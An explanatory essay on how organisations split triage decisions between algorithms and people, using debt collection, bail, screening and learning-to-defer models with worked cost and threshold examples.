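# Dividing decisions between people and machines when algorithms triage cases

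## The steps of a decision, and what sorting the cases changes

Triage means sorting cases so that they get different treatment or different amounts of human attention. Many organisations now leave the sorting to an algorithm. Tax authorities use one for debts, immigration departments for visa applications, child-protection agencies for the reports they receive, and screening programmes for mammograms. People still decide many of the cases afterwards, but they have different information than before, and they never see some cases.

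Debt collection makes a convenient first example. In Harvard Business Review's *A process for human-algorithm decision making*, Michael Mankins and Lori Sherer, partners at the consulting firm Bain & Company, describe a company's collections department before and after it adopts such an algorithm. Before, dozens of agents received hundreds of overdue accounts a day, allocated at random, with a few facts about each customer. An agent went down a standard list of alternatives and decided how to try to collect the money. Afterwards, an algorithm assembles far more facts than a person could easily take in, such as long payment histories and demographic data, and sorts the accounts into three colours. Red accounts, of low value and unlikely to pay, go straight to a collection agency. Green accounts, of high value and likely to pay, go to specially trained callers. Yellow accounts get a careful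 review by a person before anyone decides what to do. (Presumably yellow holds the mixed cases, such as a large debt with poor prospects, though Mankins and Sherer do not spell this out.)

They name no company, but HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, now works in a similar way. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC's management of tax debt* (October 2026) that 8.2 million taxpayers owed HMRC money at the end of 2025-26 and about 5,600 staff worked on collecting it, or nearly 1,500 debtors for each member of staff. HMRC buys data from credit reference agencies to judge who can pay and who is inclined to. It also passes debts to private agencies so that its own officers can concentrate on complex cases, as HMRC (2025) explained in an update to its debt strategy. HMRC has too few staff to give every debtor careful individual attention,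 so it has to sort them in some way.

### Four steps, before and after

Mankins and Sherer break a decision into four steps. First, someone gathers the facts. Second, someone uses them to develop options and weighs these against agreed criteria. Third, a decision maker chooses an option. Fourth, the organisation commits itself to action.

Software takes over most of the fact-gathering. The agent used to work from whatever came with the account. Now people do their part earlier, when they decide which facts to collect and how much weight to give each one, and a fact nobody chose to collect cannot affect the sorting. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in the Dutch office that awards student grants. Its officials once knew most of their applicants, and sometimes phoned a student or the dean to ask how things were going. As computers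 took over the assessment, the office needed answers that fitted a form. Bovens and Zouridis argue that automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it.

Before the accounts were sorted, the agent considered the whole standard list of options for each one. After the sorting, a red account has only one option left. Designers can also build the experience of the best decision makers into the model, so that it removes weak options before an agent sees them. People now have to decide which tiers exist and what treatment each one gets, and train staff to use the results. Choosing the tiers and treatments is separate from making the prediction, though the two are easily confused. An estimate that a customer has a 20% chance of paying does not imply that an agency should have the account. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes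 a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and points out that many different recommendations are consistent with the same prediction.

Agents used to make the choice for every account, but now how much is left to choose depends on the account's colour. Nobody chooses individually for a red account. For a green account, the sorting fixes who will call but leaves open how to approach the customer. For a yellow account, a person still makes the choice. Mankins and Sherer want companies to inform these remaining choices with "test-and-learn" experiments, which compare channels and messages to see which bring in the most money for the least cost and irritation. People have to pick the experiments and interpret the results, which is a substantial job. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC, despite all its data, still needs to understand better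 which interventions work best in which circumstances.

The last step, action, changes least in their example. People still make the calls, though they are different people: agency staff, trained callers, or the agents who reviewed the yellow accounts. The company needs software that builds the new rules into its workflow, after which a red account can reach the agency without anyone approving the transfer. A Chinese online lender also automates the calls, permanently leaving nearly all newly overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to compare AI callers with human ones. At the Dutch collection agency in *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024), an algorithm chose whom to call, but people still made the calls. An organisation can therefore automate the choice alone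 or the action as well, so it helps to consider each step separately.

Mankins and Sherer also claim that analytics can raise the efficiency of a decision process by as much as 25%. They cite no study and do not define efficiency, and Sherer heads an analytics practice at a firm that sells this kind of advice. The figure therefore deserves little weight, though their account of where the work goes is more useful. HMRC's experience suggests that such a figure would be hard to establish. Tax debt fell from 5.6% of receipts in 2022-23 to 4.7% in 2025-26, and the National Audit Office grants that credit data had "some success", but HMRC also took on 20% more staff between 2023-24 and 2025-26, which the auditors call key.

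### Scores, tiers and thresholds

The colours are usually based on a risk score, which is an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is in a given case. For the accounts, the outcome could be that the customer never pays. A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, so that among accounts with a score of 70%, about 70 customers in 100 never pay. To be useful, a score must also rank non-payers above payers. If 40% of all customers never pay and the algorithm gives every account a score of 40%, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help sort the accounts. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs of one payer and one non-payer in which the non-payer has the higher score. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes, the AUC is 50% for a score that carries no information and 100% for a perfect one.

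A risk tier is a range of scores whose cases are all handled the same way, and a threshold is the score that separates one tier from the next. In the red-yellow-green scheme, the tier also depends on the size of the debt, so a real system would need either different thresholds for different amounts or a score that combines risk and debt size.

Unless the score is perfect, any threshold produces errors. Suppose that accounts above it go to the agency. A false positive is then a customer who would have paid but is sent to the agency, so the company pays the agency's fee and may lose the customer. A false negative is a customer who never pays but stays with the company's own callers, who waste time on the account. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

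Where to put it depends on what each error costs. Say, with invented figures, that a false positive costs £60 and a false negative £20. For an account with risk r, sending it to the agency has an expected cost of (1 − r) × £60, and keeping it has an expected cost of r × £20. These are equal when

r = 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%,

so the company should send away accounts that score above 75% and keep the rest. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs. Now suppose the callers get busier, so that wasting their time costs £60 too. The threshold falls to 50%. Neither the algorithm nor the customers have changed, but everyone with a score between 50% and 75% now deals with an agency.

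The same reasoning applies where the stakes are higher than an unpaid bill. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining a person, then, by the calculation in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a court would detain defendants with at least a 50% chance of committing one. People often use 50% as a default without doing this calculation. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that default well motivated if false positives and false negatives cause equal losses and the prediction model is correctly specified. Doctors rarely face equal losses. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for medicine, rejects thresholds chosen only to maximise a statistical measure. It explains a threshold by the false positives a doctor would accept, which is up to 19 for each true positive at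 a threshold of 5%, and up to three for every two true positives at 40%.

Practice is often cruder. According to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), practitioners in many settings choose the threshold on predictive performance alone, for instance by requiring that the algorithm catch some minimum share of the true cases, and they don't adjust it when staffing changes. Another common policy is to match the threshold to capacity, so if the trained callers can handle 500 accounts a day, the threshold is set to select 500. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the organisation's priorities determine the threshold when capacity is abundant, and the threshold tightens when capacity runs short. Under either of the last two policies, a customer's treatment can depend on how many callers came to work that week.

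### One choice for thousands of people

An agent who picks the wrong option for an account makes one mistake. A manager can affect many accounts at once without ever speaking to a customer, because moving the threshold from 75% to 50% determines how every account in between is treated, every month until someone reconsiders the threshold.

Kentucky's bail system shows how much a cutoff between risk levels can matter. From 2011 to 2013, court officers there scored people after arrest on a dozen yes-or-no questions to predict who would fail to appear in court or be rearrested before trial. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), 0–5 points counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. The officers told judges the level but not the points, so a defendant with 13 points looked the same as one with 6, while a defendant with 14 was reported as high risk. Having no verified means of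 support added one point, which could move a defendant from moderate to high risk.

In June 2011 the state legislature began recommending that judges not set money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail, in low- and moderate-risk cases. It made no recommendation for high-risk cases. Just before the change, 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate tiers, and judges had let the defendant go without money bail in only 32% of them. The scoring method stayed the same. Albright estimates that the legislature's recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

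Bovens and Zouridis call an organisation in which this shift is complete a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion, the freedom to decide within the rules, passes from caseworkers to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into a decision tree. Dutch speeding fines are one of their examples. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that followed, a camera photographs the licence plate, a computer issues a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and an official looks at the case only if the driver appeals. The more cases a system decides, the more people its designers' mistakes can affect. The programmers of the student grant system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court did not accept.

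Officials sometimes used their older discretion unfairly. Dutch grant officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. A fixed rule prevents such decisions but gives far more power to whoever writes it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) class organisations that use data science to target their interventions as system-level bureaucracies. The rules are not always well supervised. The US Government Accountability Office, in *IRS Case Selection* (2015), found that the American tax authority already categorised and routed unpaid tax cases largely by automated means, without adequate internal controls.

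### What people do with a sorted case

An automated case is one the machine decides alone, such as a red account or a Dutch speeding fine. In an assisted case, a person decides after seeing the machine's score or advice. Yellow accounts are assisted cases, and passing them from the machine to an agent is called deferral. Green accounts don't fit neatly into either category, because the algorithm decides who makes the call and the caller decides the rest.

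An override is a decision that departs from what the score or advice implies. An agent might see a score of 80% on a yellow account, notice that the customer has just started a new job, and offer a payment plan instead of calling in the agency. Overriding can be very easy. In Kentucky, a judge only had to give a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

People may also defer too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, as when a caller treats a green account as routine although the customer has gone bankrupt. They also act on incorrect advice, as when an agent sends a good customer to the agency because the score was high. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task,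 the interface and who is accountable. In the extreme case, people rubber-stamp the output, approving it without any judgement. By the early 1980s Dutch grant officials were still formally responsible for every application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice the officials "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. The computer was effectively deciding cases that were formally only assisted.

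However, agreement with the machine proves nothing by itself. If the score is better than the agent's own judgement, the agent should mostly follow it, and an override may be the mistake. Only outcomes can show which was right, and the sorting hides some of them. Once every red account goes to the agency, the company no longer learns what its own callers would have collected. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an organisation sees outcomes only for cases it treated in a certain way. Lenders have the same problem, as McKay points out, because they see which borrowers default but not what rejected applicants would have repaid.

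So we need evidence about which steps a machine can take, and in which cases. An algorithm that is good at picking whom to call may be poor at making the calls. A person and a machine together may do better than either alone (called complementarity) on the yellow accounts but not on the green ones. And a machine may look reliable on the red accounts only because nobody checks them.

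## Theories of dividing a decision between people and machines, step by step

### A list of who does what better

The oldest theory still in regular use for dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) compared their abilities in eleven statements. The working group behind the report, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited, judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part years later, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at responding fast and with smooth force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. If the list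 were applied literally to an overdue account, a computer would do the arithmetic and an agent would make the judgements.

The group compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Machines now do some of the tasks the list assigned to people. In 1951 no one had built a machine that could reason inductively, or form a general rule from many cases, but modern risk scores are produced this way. Crowston and Bolici explain in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work* that programmers once had to write explicit if-then rules, whereas a machine-learning system learns which output fits which input from a large set of past examples. Software now also finds patterns in mammograms, another job the list would have reserved for people.

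*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects objections that updating the two columns every few years would not resolve. Critics object that the list assigns each task permanently to people or machines, and that it has no place for tasks that both do well or both do badly. Some reject the idea of fixed strengths, because giving a task to a computer changes what people are good at. An agent who no longer works out payment plans, for example, may stop noticing when one is wrong. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list because they think it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that organisations automate a function once machines surpass people at it. They may well be right, but they offer this as an explanation of past choices rather than a guide to design, so it is of limited help to a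 manager with a queue of yellow accounts.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) offers a recent alternative, which sorts tasks by their complexity and the harm an error would do. AI would run simple, low-risk tasks alone and assist people with those in between. On complex, high-risk tasks, people would lead and the AI would criticise their reasoning. This scheme will become outdated more slowly than Fitts's, though it still depends on what AI can currently do. It also classifies whole tasks, while triage has to separate cases within one task. Debt collection, for example, includes both a forgotten £30 bill and a bankrupt family business.

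### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an automated pump. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still have the doctor choose the treatment unaided.

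For selecting a decision, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

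These stages only roughly match the four steps of the collections decision. Gathering facts corresponds to acquisition, choosing to selection, and carrying out the decision to action. Developing and weighing options starts in analysis (how likely is this customer to pay?) and continues into selection (what could the company do about it?). A risk score belongs to analysis. A tier with a fixed treatment belongs to selection because, as Crowston and Bolici note, the threshold converts a score into a decision. An organisation that adds a threshold and a treatment to an existing score has therefore automated another stage, though it may see this as a minor change of settings.

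Take one yellow account, with invented details, in two offices that use the same data and the same model.

| Stage | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software collects payment history and credit data | Software collects the same data |
| Analysing it | Software shows an 80% risk that the customer never pays | Software shows the same 80% |
| Selecting a decision | The agent chooses, with no suggestion (level 1) | Software picks the collection agency, and the agent has until 5 p.m. to veto (level 6) |
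| Carrying it out | The agent phones the customer | Software transfers the account |

The customer has just started a new job, which the data do not yet include. In office A, the account stays where it is until the agent acts, so the agent has a reason to phone and may hear about the job. In office B, the agent sees a screen of pending transfers and needs a reason to stop one. The new job would be a reason, but the screen doesn't show it. If the agent is ill that day, the account in office A waits, while the account in office B goes to the agency.

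Office A will not always do better, because its agent may believe an excuse that would rightly have counted for little in the score. Parasuraman and colleagues would first compare the two designs by their effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the process), complacency and loss of skill. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision are. Agents in office B probably have a lighter workload, and those in office A probably know their accounts better.

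### The work left over for people

Either way, the agent gets whatever the designers did not automate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this is a poor way to design a job. She was writing about industrial plants where computers handled normal running and operators took over when something went wrong. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to eliminate them, yet still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hard ones.

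People then come to the hard part worse prepared than before. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also lose context. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone called to an emergency has to act on minimal information.

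Monitoring is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. The deeper problem is that the company asks operators to check the decisions of a computer it installed because the computer decides better than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Fitts's group had reached a similar view three decades earlier, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

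The point about monitoring applies almost unchanged to a tiered caseload. A supervisor cannot recompute thousands of scores, and a wrong score looks just like a right one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an outdated model keeps producing plausible numbers. Feedback is also slower than in a plant, where an operator sees the temperature move within minutes. An agent may wait months to learn whether a customer paid.

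The argument about lost practice fits less well. An operator in an automated plant may do very little for most of a shift. An agent on yellow accounts handles difficult cases all day, and so gets more practice at them than before but loses contact with ordinary cases. Someone who joins after the sorting begins may never see a customer who simply pays, and may misjudge how unusual a yellow account is. Agents are also under less time pressure, because they can reread a file before acting, unlike an operator facing a runaway reactor. The plant comparison becomes closer if the scoring system goes down and all the red and green accounts come back at once to staff who have never handled them.

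One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A collections department could similarly give every agent a few red and green accounts each week. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in training. That could reduce the savings for a company that automated to cut staff costs.

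### What happens when the automation breaks down

In 2014 four human-factors researchers tested this trade-off by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it automated a later stage, or the same stage more fully. The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs within each study and correlated the ranks. A correlation of +1 means that performance always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

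While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (+0.51, from 16 studies). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34, from nine studies). Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation increased, though results varied considerably between studies. The researchers found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

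They also looked separately at six studies in which automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. The trade-off there was much steeper, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They argue that choosing an action oneself keeps one aware of the situation, so a person who no longer chooses is less ready to take over. In collections, automation crosses from analysis to selection when it gives an agent a decision to veto rather than a score. The researchers recommend that, where taking over matters, people keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

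The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students on simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who want research to address real operating environments, agree with another critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The evidence is also incomplete for triage. A scoring system fails more often by giving a wrong score while everything appears normal than by breaking down completely, and a wrong score is harder to notice. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to prefer office A for accounts where the agent may need to step in, but little reason to put an agent on every red account, where the routine gain may be worth more.

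### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a break in the ten-level scale between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until the person approves, whereas at level 6 the decision takes effect unless the person objects. They call the person's role at level 5 constitutive, because the process cannot produce a decision without the person, and the role at level 6 corrective, because the process runs by itself and the person can only stop or change it. The usual names are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux compare the two roles to a gate and a switch. The agent in office A has the constitutive role and the agent in office B has the corrective one, which is why their sick days have such different results.

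Being a gate does not make a person careful. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is constitutive even if they never read one, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor with a working switch may protect people better than such a rubber stamp. (The law has its own tests of human involvement, which need not follow this line.)

Corrective work can also happen at different times. The agent in office B can stop a transfer before it takes effect. A manager who reads a weekly report can change how the system treats later accounts, but not the ones already transferred. A manager who sets the threshold in advance and revises it after seeing the results corrects the system without looking at any individual account. For many red accounts, this is the only correction available, and it depends on the manager returning to the threshold.

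Often one person holds both roles. A company may expect the agent who decides yellow accounts to also notice when the scores drift. Baum and Laux regard this as a conflict because the agent is part of the process that needs checking. Long use of a score may also shift an agent's judgements of customers towards the model's scores, so the agent's agreement with them is no longer an independent check. Baum and Laux suggest adding overseers elsewhere in the organisation and showing agents where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

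Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop the first suggestion in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that Baum and Laux helped to write. They separate those who do the task from those who oversee it, and divide oversight into three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means to do it. An agent with one afternoon to decide whether to veto 400 pending transfers would be in that position.

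### Human review on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that a machine make the first decision in every case and that a person review it only if someone affected appeals. Dutch officials now handle speeding fines in much this way. The paper's main examples are medical, such as the allocation of donated kidneys.

Having people review only appeals costs less, since most people will not appeal. Cohen and colleagues also argue that adding a person to the first decision can make it worse, because human judges are less consistent than algorithms and may respond to irrelevant information. An appeal brings in a person when the algorithm may have missed a relevant fact. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, after an example by Paul Meehl. In his example, a model may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but not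 in the week after the professor breaks a leg. Such facts are too rare to be in the model but decisive when they occur. The new job on the yellow account is one, and the customer knows about it even if the agent does not.

The design borrows further from the courts. On questions purely of accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, reviewers would defer to the machine unless it had clearly erred, but they would consider afresh whether the model is unfair. One team would hear similar appeals together, because some faults show only across many cases. For example, Cohen and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care as a measure of need, and so assigned fewer resources to Black patients than to others who were just as ill.

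All of this depends on people appealing. They have to know that a decision was made, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and confidence to challenge it. A customer whose account goes to an agency may not know that it was sent there because of a score. Cohen and colleagues recognise that the well-resourced may appeal most, and propose free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders. But they also consider fees and penalties to discourage frivolous appeals, which could put off the same people the assistants are meant to help. They acknowledge that little direct evidence compares this arrangement with others.

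A more basic limit is that appeals correct mistakes in only one direction. A debtor wrongly sent to an agency may complain, but one wrongly treated leniently will not. The company bears that loss and can look for it in its own accounts. In breast screening, however, a woman whose cancer the software missed receives an all-clear and has no reason to question it. Similarly, a child whose abuse report the software ranked too low is unlikely to know that there was a report.

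## Mathematical models of which cases to leave to the machine

An organisation that does not want to rely on appeals has to decide in advance which cases a person will see. Computer scientists treat this as an optimisation problem, usually called learning to defer. Their models need two estimates for every case: the chance that the machine would get it wrong and the chance that a person would. A short calculation then gives the best division of the cases. Most of the difficulty is in making the estimates, especially the one about people.

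### The deferral rule

Take one account, and let m be the probability that the machine handles it wrongly and h the probability that a person does. An error costs C whoever makes it, and a review costs k in staff time. Automating the account has an expected cost of m × C, and deferring it has an expected cost of h × C + k. The company should therefore defer when

m × C > h × C + k,

which is the same as m − h > k ÷ C. If the handling of one account does not affect the others, the company minimises its total cost by applying this rule to each account separately.

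Suppose, using invented figures, that an error costs £60 and a review costs £10. A review is then worthwhile only if the machine's error rate exceeds the agent's by more than 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percentage points. If the machine would get a yellow account wrong 35% of the time and an agent would get it wrong 15% of the time, the gap is 20 points, so the company should have an agent review it. If a review costs £13, the gap has to exceed about 22 points, and the company should automate the same account.

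Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that without a review cost, the machine should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Older work, going back to 1970, let a machine decline a case for a fixed penalty regardless of who then decided it, so only the machine's confidence mattered. Under that approach, a machine that is 65% sure about an account would treat it the same way whether the available agent is right 85% or 60% of the time, although deferring helps only with the better agent.

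Reviewers often don't have time for every case worth reviewing. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that when people can review only a limited share of cases, the best policy is still a threshold on the difference between the two expected errors. The company ranks its accounts by m − h, and people work down the list until they run out of time or reach accounts that the machine handles better. To see why, suppose that a person reviews an account with a gap of 5 points while one with a gap of 20 points goes unreviewed. Reviewing the second account instead would prevent 0.15 more errors on average and take no extra staff time, so the original policy was not the best.

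The proof assumes that both error rates are known, but nobody knows them for a new account. Okati and colleagues therefore train another model to imitate the ideal policy, and that model can also be wrong.

### Better on average, but not on every case

An algorithm can beat experts on average and still do worse on some cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, looked for such cases in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that is caused by high blood sugar and can lead to blindness. The algorithm analyzes a photograph of the back of the eye, and the decision is whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test image independently. Doctors had also discussed each image and agreed on a grade, which Raghu and colleagues treated as the truth.

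The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong. Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks to find these images in advance. One predicted where doctors would disagree with each other (a stand-in for human error), and the other predicted where the algorithm would be wrong. They ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions, automated those where the algorithm had the greatest predicted advantage, and left the rest to doctors. The error rate fell to roughly 3.5%, so full automation was not the best policy.

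Some of that improvement came from having more doctors grade each remaining image. Raghu and colleagues assumed that if the algorithm takes half the images, the same staff can grade each of the others twice instead of once. An organisation that automates half its cases and then halves its staff would lose that part of the benefit. Performance improved much further when the researchers ranked the images by the errors that doctors and the algorithm had actually made, though no one could do this in practice. They conclude that better predictions of who will be wrong might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

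All these figures come from grades that doctors had already given, and no doctor in the study worked through a queue of deferred images. The algorithm is also several years old, so the half-point improvement is weak evidence about current systems. Okati and colleagues' general result is more durable. They prove that if people make fewer errors than the machine on any group of cases, however small, deferring some cases produces fewer errors than full automation. This result doesn't account for the cost of the reviews, and as machines improve, the group may become too small to justify keeping reviewers.

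### A thousand accounts

An invented caseload shows how much depends on the estimate of human error. A company has 500 green accounts, 200 red and 300 yellow. On its own, the machine picks the wrong treatment for 3% of the green accounts, 6% of the red and 35% of the yellow. People pick the wrong treatment for 15% of accounts, a rate assumed for now to be the same for every colour.

| Who decides | Errors on green | Errors on red | Errors on yellow | Total |
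|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 15 | 12 | 105 | 132 |
| People decide everything | 75 | 30 | 45 | 150 |
| People decide yellow, machine the rest | 15 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| As above, but people have time for only 200 yellow accounts | 15 | 12 | 65 | 92 |
| People decide all yellow accounts but err on 30% of them | 15 | 12 | 90 | 117 |

A company that compared only the first two totals would automate everything. Splitting the accounts between people and the machine instead cuts the errors from 132 to 72. If people have time for only 200 yellow accounts, the machine decides the other 100 and the errors rise to 92, still well below either total without a split.

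The last row drops the assumption that people do equally well on every colour. A company that says its agents err on 15% of accounts has probably averaged over all of them, including the easy ones. Yellow accounts are hard for the machine, and the reasons, such as a short payment history or conflicting records, may make them hard for people too. If people err on 30% of yellow accounts and about 9% of the others, their overall average is still 15%, but the split now makes 117 errors, only 15 fewer than the machine alone.

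If a review costs £10 and an error costs £60, reviewing the 300 yellow accounts costs £3,000. If people err on 15% of them, the reviews prevent 60 errors worth £3,600, so the company should pay for them. If people err on 30%, the reviews prevent only 15 errors worth £900, so the company should automate everything. The machine's performance and the agents' average error rate over the whole caseload are the same in both cases, so a company that relies on that average can choose the wrong policy. It has to measure human error on the cases it plans to defer. This takes some effort because selective labels hide part of the outcomes, but researchers have estimated a deferral rule from people's observed behaviour in a fact-checking experiment.

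### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has cost the same. Suppose first that sending a good customer to the agency and keeping a customer who never pays both cost £20, that a review costs £2, and that people misjudge 15% of payers and 15% of non-payers. Keeping an account with risk r has an expected cost of r × £20, and sending it to the agency has an expected cost of (1 − r) × £20, so the machine's threshold is 50%. A review has an expected cost of 0.15 × £20 + £2 = £5. Both of the machine's options cost more than £5 when r is between 25% and 75%, so people should review the accounts in that range.

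Now let the loss of a good customer cost £100, five times as much as before. The threshold at which the machine should send an account away rises to 100 ÷ (100 + 20), or 83%. The expected cost of a review changes as well, because people also send some good customers to the agency:

0.15 × [(1 − r) × £100 + r × £20] + £2 = £17 − £12r.

Keeping the account costs more than reviewing it when r is above 53%, and sending it to the agency costs more than reviewing it when r is below 94%. The range for review therefore moves from 25–75% to 53–94%. An account with a score of 40% used to get a review but now stays with the company's callers automatically, because wrongly keeping an account is now the cheaper mistake. An account with a score of 90% used to go straight to the agency but now goes to a person. If the company keeps the old range, its agents will spend much of their time on the wrong accounts,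 however accurate the scores are. The company should also measure its agents again, since agents who hear that lost customers are expensive will probably use the agency less.

An organisation may also care whether a person or the machine made an error. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by weighting the machine's errors by a factor λ, for instance because its mistakes are harder to find and correct. With λ = 5 in the example of the thousand accounts, and with people again erring on 15% of every colour, a red account counts as a 30% risk if the machine decides it, so it should go to a person. A green account counts as a 15% risk, the same as a person's before the cost of review is added.

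Automating some cases can still make sense when λ is high. Raghu and colleagues could pick out a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, so counting each machine error five times made no difference for that group. Even ranking the images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which requires no extra model, gave an error-free group of 35%. But making no errors in a test doesn't show that a group is free of risk. If a machine makes no errors on 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would matter a great deal with a λ of 100.

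### Training a model that will not decide every case

The calculations above take the model as given, but a model trained to decide every case is usually the wrong one to use when people handle some of them. Mozannar and Sontag show this with two groups of cases. In the larger group, the right answer follows a complicated pattern that experts recognise, partly from information the model does not have. In the smaller group, a simple rule works. A simple model trained to reduce average error over both groups fits neither. If its designers know that experts will take the larger group, they can fit the model to the smaller one.

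Okati and colleagues prove a more general version. Training adjusts a model until no small change would reduce its average error, so any small change that helps on some cases does equal harm on others. When people take over some cases, this balance usually no longer holds for the rest, and a further adjustment would reduce the model's errors on them. The exception is when small changes to the model would have no net effect on its error across the deferred cases.

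The benefit of training the model and the deferral rule together depends on the model and the amount of data. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 artificial data sets with two groups, and joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. With a flexible model and 50,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals, the advantage was only about one point, but with 2,000 photographs it was nearly eight (70% accuracy against 62%). A department with a few thousand past cases would probably see an advantage closer to the larger figures.

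Accuracy figures also don't show how much work is left to people. In a test using real crowdworkers' answers, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the separate method. But the machine labeled only 52% of the images under joint training, compared with 79% under the separate method, so people had to label more than twice as many. Whether the gain of 1.2 percentage points justifies the extra work depends on the cost of review, which the accuracy figures don't include.

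Adding a fair reviewer can even make a system less fair. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator of offensive tweets who was equally accurate for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other harmless tweets. This gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the moderator alone, but 0.45 for the two together when the system was trained by the separate method. Joint training did not significantly reduce the combined gap. An organisation therefore has to test the person and the machine together.

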